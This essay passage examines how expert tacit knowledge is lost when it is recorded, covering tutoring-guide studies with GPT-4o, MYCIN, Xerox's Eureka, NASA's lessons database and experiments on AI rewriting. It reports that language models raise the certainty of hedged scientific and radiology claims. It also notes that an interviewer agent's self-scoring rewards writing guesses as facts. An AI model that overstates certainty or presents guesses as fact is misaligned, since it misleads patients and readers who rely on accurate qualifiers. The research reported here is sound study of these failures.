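Why experts leave steps out is also uncertain. Sullivan and colleagues attribute the gaps to automation. They argue that with practice, surgeons perform a skill without conscious attention and lose access to its steps. The surgeons might instead have left out details deliberately to spare a beginner, so the researchers tried to rule this out by asking each surgeon afterwards for a complete description. The 2014 result suggests that automation is only part of the explanation, because ordinary follow-up questions recovered many of the missing items. Those items were what Collins calls relational knowledge, which went unsaid only because nobody had asked. The interviewed surgeons may have had no conscious access to the items still missing, or they may have worked differently from the surgeons who wrote the list.

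Clark, in *Cognitive task analysis for expert-based instruction in healthcare*, puts the average gain in learning at 45 per cent when trainers base health-care instruction on cognitive task analysis interviews instead of current task analysis. Feldon and Stowe, in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, point out that the interview-based courses in earlier comparisons had both fuller content and a different instructional design, so either could have produced the gain.

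The time the method takes limits its use more than doubts about its value do. Sullivan and colleagues report that a trained analyst needs 30 to 35 hours to capture one hour of focused expertise. Few organisations will spend that long capturing what an expert knows about a pump, so a faster way to recover what experts leave out would be very valuable.

### A guide inferred from tutors' replies

A language model might be able to learn from what experts do, without interviewing them. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested this with online maths tutoring for American pupils in the first to fifth grades. They used an existing collection of 700 short exchanges, each ending in a pupil's mistake. Each came with the reply a novice tutor had sent and the reply an expert teacher would have given. In one exchange, Mike has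 four cookies and eats three, and the pupil says he has ten left. The novice awards a point for trying, while the expert suggests drawing four cookies and rubbing out three.

The same collection came with a guide based on what four expert tutors could say about their own work in cognitive task analysis interviews. The guide has three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind the strategy. Each step has a menu of options, such as "careless" or "misinterpret" for the error.

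Cho and colleagues then asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already old when their paper appeared, to extract the thinking process of expert maths teachers. In one version, it had no examples and relied on its training. In another, it had 320 of the exchanges, with both replies, and could write any number of steps. In the last, it had the same exchanges but had to write exactly three steps, as in the interview guide.

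The researchers tested the guides in two studies. In the first, GPT-4o followed each guide to answer pupils' mistakes in 122 exchanges it had not seen while writing the guides. In the second, people with no experience of tutoring maths each read one guide and replied to five mistakes. The researchers recruited 100 people per condition online, and 85 to 99 in each remained after exclusions. GPT-4o scored all the replies from 0 to 10 on usefulness, caring and, in the first study only, how human they sounded.

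| Guide | GPT-4o's replies: gain over no guide | Novices' replies: points behind the experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| Expert interviews, three steps | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o without exchanges | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o with exchanges, three steps | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o with exchanges, any number of steps | 0.72 | –0.09 |

The free-form guide drawn from the exchanges came first in both studies. It beat the interview guide by 0.25 points when GPT-4o wrote the replies and by 0.52 when novices did, and both differences were statistically significant. Novices who used it scored about the same as the experts, but the confidence interval runs from 0.78 points ahead of the experts to 0.61 behind, so the result does not establish that they were equal.

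The free-form guide's advantage was mostly in tone. Among the novices, it improved caring by 0.82 points over the interview guide but made no significant difference to usefulness. Two of its eight steps explain this, one having the tutor begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort and the other having the tutor end with encouragement. The interview guide lists encouragement as one of many options. About 60 per cent of the replies written with the free-form guide opened with a phrase such as "Good try", compared with about 40 per cent of those written with the guide that GPT-4o wrote without exchanges.

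### How much of this was tacit knowledge

The paper presents the result as support for Polanyi's claim that people know more than they can tell. A comparison with ordinary teaching advice makes that harder to accept. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o two sets of general tips on handling wrong answers from college and university websites. Overall, replies written with these tips did not score significantly differently from replies written with the free-form guide. The tips did as well or better on caring, while the guide scored 0.40 and 0.60 points higher than the two sets of tips on usefulness. Much of what the experts failed to mention in their interviews was therefore already on public web pages. The usefulness result is better evidence that the exchanges taught GPT-4o something specific to maths, and the worse performance of the tips for writing tutors also supports this.

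The format of the interview guide also put it at a disadvantage. It sorts a tutor's choices into categories without matching strategies to errors, and novices have to work out for themselves what to say to a child. When GPT-4o had the same exchanges but was limited to three steps, its guide did no better than the interview guide in either study. The experts may have been able to supply everything in the longer guide if somebody had asked them for instructions.

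The scoring needs similar caution. GPT-4o wrote the guides and the replies in the first study, and it marked the replies in both studies. Eight people with tutoring experience checked its marking on 40 replies. Their rankings agreed well with GPT-4o's overall (a correlation of 0.71), very well on caring (0.79) and only moderately on usefulness (0.54). This agreement supports the broad ordering, but 40 replies is a small sample for confirming a difference of a quarter of a point. Marks from xAI's Grok 4 Fast showed a similar pattern. No pupil saw any of the new replies, so nobody knows whether the higher-scoring ones would have taught more maths.

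Results with other models were mixed. Claude 3 Haiku, a weaker model from 2024, wrote guides that did worse than the experts' interview guide. The main result held with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, but their guides written from exchanges were not significantly better than the guide written without any. If a newer model can write an equally good guide from its training alone, it may hardly need to watch the expert in primary-school maths. That fits the economists' view that a lot of supposedly tacit knowledge is already written down somewhere. It gives little reason to expect the same for a pumping station, because no website describes how that station behaves.

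### Why inference differs from polishing

A model that polishes the technician's note has only her words and its training. Cho's model also had a record of what experts and novices did in the same hundreds of cases. If the technician's company logged every start-up, with the age of the pump, the pressure readings and how long she waited, a model might find that she waits twenty minutes after a line has been opened, which she might not know herself. The company could also check this rule on start-ups the model had not seen.

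This approach suits tutoring unusually well because everything the tutor does is a line of text. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that expert behaviour in tutoring is structured and relatively easy to observe, and that sales or negotiation may be harder. A log would not record the sound of the motor, and it would be blank when an expert like Islam's specialists decided to wait. A rule that matches the technician's behaviour would also not explain her reason for it.

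AI inference can also remove the conditions that determine which advice applies. The interview guide first has the tutor identify the kind of error the pupil has made, since a guess and a careless slip may need different replies. GPT-4o's free-form guide uses the same eight steps for every mistake, including an explanation, probing questions and a corrective example, and doesn't indicate when a tutor should skip one. This guide still scored higher when tested on replies of a sentence or two to primary-school pupils. In work where exceptions are rare and serious, a summary of what experts usually do could leave out the cases for which people need an expert.

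### Language models as interviewers

A model could instead question the expert, as Klein's interviewers do, and follow up on vague answers at almost no cost. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025) built an agent for a modest version of this task. The agent starts with only the name and columns of a company data table and writes a description of the table by questioning employees one at a time, beginning with junior staff. After each answer, it updates the description, lists what is missing, and then asks another question or moves on to someone the employee has recommended.

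The researchers ran 864 simulations with companies of different sizes and structures, and the agent recovered the complete description in 94.9 per cent of them. It could do so without speaking to the one specialist who had known everything at the start, by piecing the facts together from colleagues. But the employees were also language models, and each could state the facts about the table that it had received as the simulation spread them, much as an infection spreads. The experiment therefore tests whether an agent can find out who knows what, which is a real problem in large firms, but not whether it can help people say what they have never put into words. Researchers could run a more demanding test based on the 2014 airway study by having a model interview surgeons, checking the results against an independent list, and seeing whether it improves on the human interviewer's 66 per cent.

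After each conversation, the agent marks its own description out of ten, with an automatic deduction if the description admits uncertainty about what a column means. Its instructions also include the line "Guesswork is not allowed." The deduction gives the agent a reason to keep asking questions, as a good interviewer does. But when nobody in the company is certain what a column means, the agent can raise its mark only by writing a guess as a fact.

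Real employees may also prefer not to answer. In *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority*, Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran followed AI developers at a large fashion company for four years as they tried to learn from store managers, stock allocators and finance staff. They cite earlier research in which experts withheld or obscured what they knew for fear of losing power or their jobs, the same fear that prompted the "anti-distillation" tool in China. In the two projects they compare, the developers learned more when it was clear whose job a task was, the task was central to that job, and everyone did it in much the same way. Where people did the work differently, the expertise was scattered and harder to collect, and interviewing one expert would have captured only one way of doing it.

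## Earlier attempts to store expertise in expert systems and knowledge databases

Organisations stored experts' experience in computers long before language models existed. From the 1970s, researchers built expert systems, programs that use knowledge supplied by specialists to perform or guide a specialist's task. Large employers later set up databases in which staff recorded what they had learned on the job. These projects are useful evidence of how judgment is lost, because several of the builders published their internal arguments or went back years later to find out why other people could not learn from what they had stored. They cannot show how much a modern model drops when it polishes a text, because people did the rewriting, often in formats much stricter than prose.

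### How MYCIN turned "suggests" into a number

MYCIN was a program for diagnosing severe infections, such as meningitis, and recommending antibiotics. Edward Shortliffe developed it at Stanford University in the 1970s for his doctorate, under the direction of the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan and others. Infectious-disease specialists supplied the medical knowledge, which the team stored as if-then rules, eventually about 500 of them. Under one rule, if a patient had bacterial meningitis, the evidence about the organism was only circumstantial, and the patient was taking corticosteroids, MYCIN counted this as evidence for several bacteria, with a weight of 0.4 for *E. coli* and 0.2 for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*.

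These weights came from the way the specialists talked. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter in Buchanan and Shortliffe's book on the project, reports that the doctors who supplied the first rules used phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to". An earlier Stanford program that interpreted chemical measurements had worked with rules that held without exception, but the MYCIN team decided that medicine needed a measure of doubt. They gave each conclusion a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

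A positive factor is roughly the share of the existing doubt that a piece of evidence removes. When two rules with positive factors a and b supported the same conclusion, MYCIN combined them like this:

> a + b(1 − a)

If one rule supports *E. coli* with a factor of 0.4 and another with 0.6, the first leaves 0.6 of the doubt. The second removes 0.6 of that, or 0.36, so the combined factor is 0.4 + 0.36 = 0.76. Taking the rules in the opposite order gives 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, which is also 0.76.

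Evidence against a conclusion was harder to handle. At first MYCIN totalled the support and the opposition separately and subtracted the opposition from the support. Eight or nine supporting rules could bring the support to 0.999, but a single contrary rule with a strength of 0.8 would then cut the result to 0.199. MYCIN treated anything up to 0.2 as not known, so one such rule could cancel any amount of support. From about 1977 the program divided the difference by one minus the smaller of the two totals, which gives 0.99 in the same case.

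### What the number kept of the doctor's doubt

Certainty factors preserved more of the experts' doubt than the pump manual did of the technician's. Every "suggests" became a number that the program used in reaching its conclusions, and a doctor who asked for the reasoning would see 0.2 next to a weak conclusion.

The factor combined several kinds of doubt in one number, so nobody could tell them apart. It reflected how much more likely the evidence made a diagnosis, but also how harmful a mistake would be. Several organisms can infect a burned patient, but the rule for burns names only *Pseudomonas*, because it often kills and resists most common antibiotics. The factor also reflected how uncertain the rule itself was. A 0.2 could mean that the evidence raised the probability by a fairly precise 20 per cent, or that the specialist felt only 20 per cent sure there was any connection. Some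 specialists could have said how much they trusted their own numbers, but the format had nowhere to record it. If the pump technician had entered "wavering pressure, faulty seal, 0.6", nobody could have told whether seals are usually to blame or are the most harmful fault to miss.

In February 1976 the team argued about this by email, and the chapter reprints the messages. Victor Yu, the doctor writing the meningitis rules, had many weak clues to enter and gave some of them factors as low as 0.05. Under the combining formula, four such clues reach about 0.19, which counts as not known, but a fifth raises the total to 0.23. William Clancey, then a student on the project, objected that nobody had a reliable sense of the difference between 0.05 and 0.1. He also thought that clues that made sense individually might not make sense together. A specialist who saw a strange combination would stop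 and ask why somebody had prescribed steroids to this patient, while the program would just add up the evidence. Yu replied that he had kept the clues separate because he believed they were independent.

Jan Aikins, another member of the team, also worried that experts would disagree about the right factors. A Stanford professor of infectious diseases had told her that even if the Stanford specialists agreed on them, East Coast specialists probably would not. A doctor reading a finished rule saw one number, with no sign that equally qualified people might have chosen another.

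The arithmetic of certainty factors was also flawed. Adams, in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, showed that the factors could put diagnoses in the wrong order. Evidence that raises the probability of one disease from 80 to 90 per cent removes half the remaining doubt, giving a factor of 0.5. If the same evidence raises the probability of another disease from 20 to 80 per cent, it removes three quarters of the doubt, giving a factor of 0.75, so the less likely disease ranks higher. Adams also showed that the combining formula depends on an unstated assumption that pieces of evidence are independent, which restricts the factors experts can consistently choose. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) then proved the original definition inconsistent with the combining formulas. Shortliffe himself later co-wrote, with David Heckerman, *From Certainty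 Factors to Belief Networks*, which favours a method grounded in ordinary probability theory.

MYCIN made good decisions anyway. In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding every factor to a coarser scale. With only the values 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in three cases and the treatment in none. With only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list changed in nine cases, but the treatment changed in only three. One antibiotic often works against many organisms, so a doctor can choose the right drug even after misidentifying the organism. Adams adds that MYCIN's chains of reasoning were short, which left little room for errors to build up.

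So the exact degree of doubt hardly mattered here, and the specialists may have sensed this. Apart from conclusions they considered certain, they mostly chose factors near 0.8 or 0.2. The team suspected that they chose 0.8 because it felt like less of a commitment than 0.9, and 0.2 because it was the lowest value that would have any effect. These results come from ten cases in a field where one drug often works for several diagnoses. Rounding would do more harm where each diagnosis needs its own remedy, as with a pump that needs either a new seal or a new gauge.

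### The tetracycline rule

The more serious loss appeared when the Stanford group tried to reuse the rules for teaching. Clancey built GUIDON to tutor medical students using MYCIN's knowledge. If the rules contained what the specialists knew, students should have been able to learn from them. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 article, Clancey explains why this did not work.

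MYCIN could already explain itself after a fashion. When it asked whether a patient was a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences, the doctor could type WHY. The program replied that the answer would help to determine whether the patient was immunosuppressed. Another WHY produced the rule linking immunosuppression to steroids, and a third produced the rule linking steroids to certain bacteria. The program could go no further, because nobody had recorded what steroids have to do with bacterial meningitis. (They weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can cause an infection.)

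Clancey's best-known example is the rule "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The reason is that the antibiotic binds to growing bones and teeth and can permanently blacken the teeth. A doctor who follows the rule without knowing the reason will still protect nearly every child from this harm, and MYCIN could apply the rule without any information about teeth.

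The rule against prescribing tetracycline to children becomes a problem when the drug is the only available treatment that would cure a child's dangerous infection. A doctor who knows that the rule exists because tetracycline stains children's teeth can judge that black teeth are better than death and, in Clancey's words, "deliberately break the rule". A doctor who knows only the rule can't tell whether the drug would stain the child's teeth or stop the child's heart, because the rule would be the same in both cases. That doctor must either obey the rule and risk the child's death or break it without knowing what harm the drug might do.

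The reason for the rule also shows how exact the age limit is. In a later memoir, Clancey gives the age in the same rule as seven rather than eight. The rule is meant to protect growing teeth, so a birthday is only a convenient cutoff, but someone who has only the rule cannot tell whether the difference between seven and eight matters.

Other MYCIN rules had the same gap. Wallis and Shortliffe point out that the rule for prescribing carbenicillin together with an aminoglycoside doesn't mention that the two drugs strengthen each other against serious *Pseudomonas* infections. A novice could easily think one of the drugs was redundant.

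### Reasons the doctors could not give

The if-then format was only part of the problem. When the team asked doctors to justify rules that they believed and followed, many could not say why the rules were correct, or explained them so slowly and hesitantly that the explanation clearly played no part in their normal thinking. According to Clancey, the steps between a child's age and a decision about a drug are the same for every patient, so doctors don't need to think them through each time. The rules leave out whatever ordinary cases don't require. The surgical studies found something similar years later when experienced surgeons taught an operation.

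The loss of strategy, meaning the plan a doctor follows in deciding what to consider next, more clearly resulted from the rule format. One MYCIN rule about alcoholics with meningitis has five conditions, and the fourth is that the patient is over 17. Age has no medical role in this rule. The condition is there so that the program does not ask about a small child's drinking. Other conditions make the program settle whether the patient has meningitis before asking which bacteria might be causing it. The rule lists all five in the same style, so a student cannot tell which conditions are medical facts and which control what the program asks and when.

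The order of the questions was even more misleading. A specialist orders questions according to a theory about the patient, but MYCIN tried rules of the same kind in the order in which somebody had typed them in, so a student who copied that order would not have been learning a diagnostic method. In one session it asked about surgery, then crowded living conditions, alcohol, whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, two diseases of the throat and ear, the spleen, and finally burns.

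MYCIN's rules did not cover every case. People in the San Francisco Bay Area normally encountered the fungus *Coccidioides* only if they had travelled to the San Joaquin Valley. One year, freak winds carried it to the Bay Area, and people who had not made the trip developed *Coccidioides* meningitis. MYCIN could not diagnose these cases, but a specialist could, because the disease still spread in the usual way even though the fungus had travelled instead of the patients.

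When Clancey's group rebuilt MYCIN as NEOMYCIN, which kept the strategy separate from the medical facts, they needed many hours with the original rule authors to recover what the rules were for. The meanings of some terms had drifted. "Significance" had come to cover both evidence of an infection and the absence of contamination in a laboratory sample, because each author had used the word for whatever conclusion they wanted to influence. Nobody had a reason to notice, because the program's answers stayed correct. An organisation that keeps only the polished version of its staff's advice, and not the notes behind it, may have to do similar work after those staff have left.

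Clancey did not think that every rule should have a full explanation, because any reason can lead to a deeper one. Explaining how tetracycline binds to bone soon leads to chemistry, and most readers are satisfied to know that the drug stains children's teeth. Even a false reason can help people remember a rule. Medical students remembered that low sugar in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis by thinking of bacteria eating the sugar, although biologists had discredited the idea. But a false reason could also mislead them about when to break the rule.

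Spelling out when advice applies can also do damage. Clancey's *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) considers the advice to ask a general question before a specific one. If a designer replaces it with the exact circumstances in which it helps, such as when the doctor is in a hurry and the symptom is rare, the program has to check all of them and will no longer apply the advice in situations the designer didn't foresee, which a vague "usually" could have covered.

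MYCIN's rules included none of the reasons behind them because the rule language had no place to record them. Ordinary prose can include reasons, so MYCIN is not evidence of how often a language model would leave them out.

### Feigenbaum's bottleneck and what engineers counted as knowledge

The builders of expert systems didn't ask experts for more than rules because getting the rules was hard enough. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum described the knowledge engineer's job as using the tools of AI to solve practical problems that need an expert's knowledge. He argued that a system's success depends mainly on its knowledge and much less on its reasoning techniques. The Stanford group could reuse MYCIN's reasoning machinery for subjects as distant as structural engineering, but somebody had to collect new rules from new experts.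 Acquiring knowledge therefore became the slowest part of the work, and "the knowledge acquisition bottleneck" became a slogan of the field.

To ease the bottleneck in collecting experts' knowledge, researchers developed better interview methods, including cognitive task analysis, and software that helped experts enter rules directly. Language models seem able to collect more than any earlier method, since they can interview a whole workforce or read ten years of its messages.

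Clancey came to reject the idea that knowledge engineers simply transfer expertise. In his 1993 memoir he writes that his colleagues had treated knowledge as an inventory stored in experts' heads, which they only had to move into the program and from there to its users. He compares the engineers to priests who pass down the word from above without adding anything. In fact, the engineers had invented concepts, chosen what counted as a separate disease and organised the rules into lines of reasoning, and the doctors had worked out some of their own views in the process. If Clancey is right, quicker interviews cannot solve the whole problem, because part of what ends up in the file was not in anyone's head at the start. The person or model that writes the file makes choices about the subject, and calling the job "transfer" makes those choices hard to see.

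For this reason, he wished he had given MYCIN to medical students with a few cases it handled well, and then challenged them to find patients it would fail on and explain why. They would have learned both the rules and their limits.

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe did long fieldwork among knowledge engineers, the people who built expert systems. She found that they systematically left things out when they described their own work, using the word "work" for only some of what they did. *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993) connects this habit with the way they studied experts, since they were just as selective about which parts of an expert's work they tried to capture. The resulting systems contained an incomplete picture of what the expert did and failed in real use.

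The engineers said that a system would "fall off the knowledge cliff" when it performed well within its subject but failed abruptly just outside it, as MYCIN would have done with the wind-borne fungus. They saw this as a technical problem that more rules would solve. Forsythe thought their unspoken assumptions about what counts as knowledge were partly to blame. If so, more rules of the same kind would only slightly extend the range of cases a system could handle.

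Forsythe's evidence does not settle how much the engineers' assumptions were to blame. Roy, in *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, a student essay from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects that she focused too narrowly on the engineers and overlooked the limits of the notation they had to use. An engineer may know that a doctor's judgment involves more than rules and still be able to record only rules. Language models have largely removed the limits of notation, so if Roy is right, AI editing should lose less than the older systems did. If Forsythe is right, the losses may persist, because a company that asks a model to extract its employees' "procedures and rules of thumb" has already decided what to count as knowledge.

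### Copier technicians who told each other stories

In the 1980s Julian Orr, an anthropologist employed by Xerox who worked with its research centre in Palo Alto, went out with Xerox's photocopier repair technicians. SmarterArticles' *AI-Rich, Experience-Poor* (2026) retells one of his cases, which a 1991 paper by John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid made famous.

A technician was working on a copier that crashed whenever he tested it, but its many error codes did not match the crashes. Xerox's documentation tied each error to a code and each code to a repair, so with unreliable codes the only official option was to replace the machine. The technician called in a specialist, who was also baffled. For about five hours, at the machine and over lunch, the two men told each other about other copiers with similar symptoms and tested each story against this one. After about a dozen anecdotes, combining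 two versions of the same past encounter led them to the fault.

In a passage quoted by Books in Progress, Orr describes diagnosis as building a coherent account of a troubled machine from scattered information. Technicians then pass the account on to colleagues, which is their main way of keeping up with how machines behave in the field. By the mid-1980s the copiers were so complex that individual machines had their own quirks and new kinds of failure kept appearing.

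A story includes details that a repair procedure leaves out, such as which machine it was, what the technician tried first, what misled them and how they finally identified the fault. Those details let a listener judge whether the current case is similar. An editor asked to "structure" the story would probably cut them, since a procedure needs only the symptom and the repair. But stories reach only the people who hear them told, and the technician with the crashing copier needed a colleague who could spare most of a day.

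### Eureka

*Communal knowledge sharing* (Whalen and Bobrow, 2011) describes Xerox's first idea for helping its technicians, an expert system that ran on their laptops and diagnosed faults. After the project built it, fieldwork showed that technicians needed little help with known problems, which were already documented. They needed help with faults that had no standard solution, and they often invented their own solutions.

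The project turned into Eureka, a database of tips by technicians for technicians. A technician who solved an unusual fault wrote up the problem and the repair. Experienced colleagues checked the tip before Xerox distributed it, and the author's name stayed on it. The names mattered because technicians already relied on knowing whom to call. KMWorld's *Revisting the Knowledge Company of the Year* describes the notes they carried, in which the useful entry was often a person, such as "Laura in Denver", rather than a part number. Eureka was meant to make that kind of knowledge available to all 14,000 Xerox technicians.

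The most quoted success of Eureka, Xerox's database of technicians' tips, happened in Brazil. According to KMWorld's *Eureka! Xerox discovers way to grow community knowledge*, technicians in São Paulo were about to replace a customer's $40,000 colour copier. Following a tip from Canada, they replaced a 90-cent connector instead, and the machine worked. The tip also went back to the factory, which could then deal with the fault at its source.

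This is one striking case from a trade magazine that admired the company, and it doesn't show how often a tip was wrong or technicians couldn't find one. The Xerox story has also changed in retelling, and *Reproducing Knowledge* (Cox, 2007) examines how the account of the technicians changed between Orr's study and a later management case study. Even so, Eureka is a useful counterexample to the idea that writing down an expert's experience must ruin it. A tip must have held much less detail than a five-hour conversation, but it dealt with a particular machine and fault, and its readers did the same job as its author.

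Two features of the system, checking by colleagues and named authors, bear directly on AI editing. The colleague who checked a tip could notice a missing condition because he had repaired the same machines. An editor without that experience, human or machine, can only compare the text with other text. The author's name let readers ask about anything the tip had left out. If the pump manual had included the technician's name and extension, a newcomer whose gauge still wavered after a new seal could have phoned her and learned that she had been wrong before. When a model merges the advice of twelve technicians into one page, readers usually can't tell whom to phone.

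### NASA's lessons learned

NASA's database, the Lessons Learned Information System, had a similar purpose but was much less successful. It was meant to save the agency from having to "relearn" past lessons. Managers had to review earlier lessons throughout a project and submit any significant new ones. Interest in the system grew after the agency lost the Mars Climate Orbiter and the Mars Polar Lander during a drive to run missions "faster, better, cheaper".

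In *Survey of NASA's Lessons Learned Process* (2001), the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, asked all of NASA's programme and project managers how well the agency passed on its lessons. GAO published its conclusions the following January in *NASA* (2002). Only 23 per cent of the managers surveyed had ever entered a lesson in the database, although the agency required it, according to Government Executive's *NASA managers not sharing lessons learned, report says* (2002). Managers found the database hard to sift through and said that it did not give them useful lessons. They were also too busy to contribute and reluctant to discuss past mistakes.

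That reluctance can discourage admissions like "though I have been wrong", the most valuable words in the technician's note. A manager who writes the same thing in an official database leaves a permanent record of a mistake where the people who decide on the next project can see it. The technicians who wrote tips for Eureka were reporting a fault in a machine and a clever repair, which is much easier to sign. Having a model tidy up the lessons would not have recovered what managers never submitted.

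GAO recommended what it had seen at organisations that shared knowledge well: firm management commitment, a proper plan, incentives for contributors, and technology that makes information easy to reach. Ten years later, the NASA Office of Inspector General found that programme and project managers still rarely used the database. Funding varied between NASA centres, nobody was properly monitoring the local work, and the agency had come to prefer other ways of sharing knowledge. The inspectors judged the database to be of "diminishing and questionable value".

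Xerox and NASA differed in too many other ways to conclude that named authors and peer checking made the difference. Xerox had thousands of technicians repairing the same few models of machine, so they could find out within weeks whether a tip worked. NASA's spacecraft are mostly one of a kind, and a manager may wait years for a problem that resembles an old one. Readers of Eureka could also test a tip on the spot for 90 cents, whereas a lesson about managing a space mission is difficult to test at all.

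The audits also measured whether people used the database, not how the lessons had changed when they were entered. A lesson that kept all its conditions would have gone unread as easily as one that had lost them. Part of the managers' complaint was about searching, which a language model could now do for them. It could find the few relevant lessons among thousands and summarise them in a paragraph, but managers would have to open the originals to learn what the summary had left out.

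## Experiments in which AI rewriting makes claims more certain or more general

Ordinary prose, unlike an expert system's rules, can include everything in the pump technician's note, so a model that rewrites the note could keep every "usually" and "on the older pumps". Researchers have tested whether models keep such qualifiers, mainly on scientific findings and medical reports, whose writers choose their hedges with some care.

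### How often people exaggerate

People also strengthen claims when they rewrite them, so a model's rate is hard to interpret without a human rate for comparison. The best-known human figures come from British health news. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, collected 462 press releases that 20 leading universities issued in 2011, the journal articles they were based on, and 668 related news stories. They used the journal articles as the baseline for judging exaggeration, without assuming that the articles were right.

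Where a study had found only a correlation, the researchers graded causal claims on a seven-step scale. "Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" is low on it, "drinking wine might increase cancer risk" is higher, and "drinking wine increases cancer risk" is at the top. A third of the press releases made a stronger claim than the article. When the release exaggerated, 81 per cent of the news stories did too, compared with 18 per cent when it did not. The gap was similar for animal research presented as if it applied to people (86 and 10 per cent) and smaller for health advice that went beyond the article's (58 and 17 per cent).

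This is itself only a correlation, and a finding that tempts a press officer to exaggerate may also tempt a journalist. The exaggeration seems to have gained the universities little, since exaggerated releases did not get significantly more coverage. The few releases that included a caveat about causation got no less coverage than the rest.

Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in a replication with the same main title, found almost the same pattern for causal claims in releases from 2014 and 2015 (82 and 16 per cent). They did not find the pattern for advice, perhaps because the method counts a journalist's sensible warning not to eat too much chocolate as exaggeration. They also describe work by Adams which found that readers do not consistently distinguish "associated with", "linked to" and "might cause", so some steps on the seven-step scale may make no difference to the public. In *Causal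 overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (2020), the group reported that press officers' causal claims had since become more careful.

### Certainty distortion in five models

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured the same tendency in language models. They call it certainty distortion, a change in how certain a claim sounds after a rewrite meant to preserve its meaning. The distortion rate is the share of rewrites that sound more or less certain than their sources.

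If a model rewrites 100 sentences and makes 20 sound more certain, 10 less certain and leaves 70 about the same, its distortion rate is 30 per cent, with a tilt towards certainty of 2 to 1. A model that made 15 sound more certain and 15 less certain would have the same distortion rate and no tilt. It would look unbiased on average, but 30 sentences would still mislead readers about how certain the claims are.

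The researchers gave five models 397 sentences stating findings from research papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen because they expressed doubt. The models paraphrased each scientific sentence and separately rewrote it as a *New York Times* journalist would. They also paraphrased each radiology sentence and simplified it for a patient. The table gives the percentage of rewrites whose certainty changed.

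| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

The rates range from 12.5 to 75.3 per cent. Many of the changes involve only a word or two. One paper stated that peer influence "appears to be" a significant factor in antibiotic decisions, but Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that the decision "is heavily influenced" by colleagues' opinions. A radiologist offered chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for an unusual space behind a patient's breastbone, but Qwen3 gave it as the explanation.

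Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. The exceptions were GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3, which raised and lowered it about equally often on the scientific sentences. On radiology, Llama lowered certainty more often than it raised it.

A hedged sentence has more room to become more certain than a firm one, so a sample full of hedges will inevitably show some shift towards certainty. Belem and colleagues therefore compared the least certain quarter of the sources with the most certain quarter. On the scientific sentences, every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50 to 75 per cent of the most hedged sources, but lowered it for only 20 to 50 per cent of the firmest. The models were therefore most likely to strengthen a claim where its author had been most doubtful. Claude and Gemini also strengthened about a fifth of the scientific sentences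 that were already confident, including one in which Gemini changed "We show" to "Our analysis proves".

### What happens when a model rewrites its own rewrite

Workplace guidance is often rewritten several times, for example from a note to a draft, then a manual page, then a summary of that page. To imitate this, Belem and colleagues had each model repeatedly paraphrase its own output to produce five versions, and compared each version with the original.

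Nearly all the change in the scientific sentences came in the first rewrite. The radiology sentences kept changing with further rewrites, mostly towards greater certainty. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20 per cent of them more certain after one paraphrase and 40 per cent after five. The share that had become less certain stayed below 15 per cent for every model except Llama.

In one example, "there could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and later "are present". An editor who compared each version only with the one before might have approved every step. The researchers suggest that radiology has more hedges to lose, with 4.84 hedging words per 100 against 1.54 in the scientific sentences, but they did not test this. An organisation could keep such changes from accumulating by making each new version from the expert's original note.

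### How far people agree about certainty

These rates depend on who or what judges which sentence sounds more certain. Belem and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.4 mini, compare each pair without telling it which sentence was the original. The model judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and the researchers counted a pair as unchanged if the model chose a different sentence each time.

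They checked this judge against 129 people with university degrees, using 240 pairs of scientific sentences. The people agreed with one another only weakly, scoring about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's verdicts correlated more strongly with the group's average opinion than a typical individual's did (0.47 against 0.34). The judge is therefore a reasonable substitute for a person, but many pairs may have no right answer.

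Some of the measured distortion could be noise. In an early trial, the researchers gave a preliminary version of the judge 100 scientific sentences, each paired with a rewrite meant to be exactly as certain as the original. The judge rated nine rewrites as more certain and four as less certain, a distortion rate of 13 per cent where there should have been none, though some of those rewrites may really have shifted slightly. The lowest rate in the table is no higher than 13 per cent, but the rates for scientific text are far above it.

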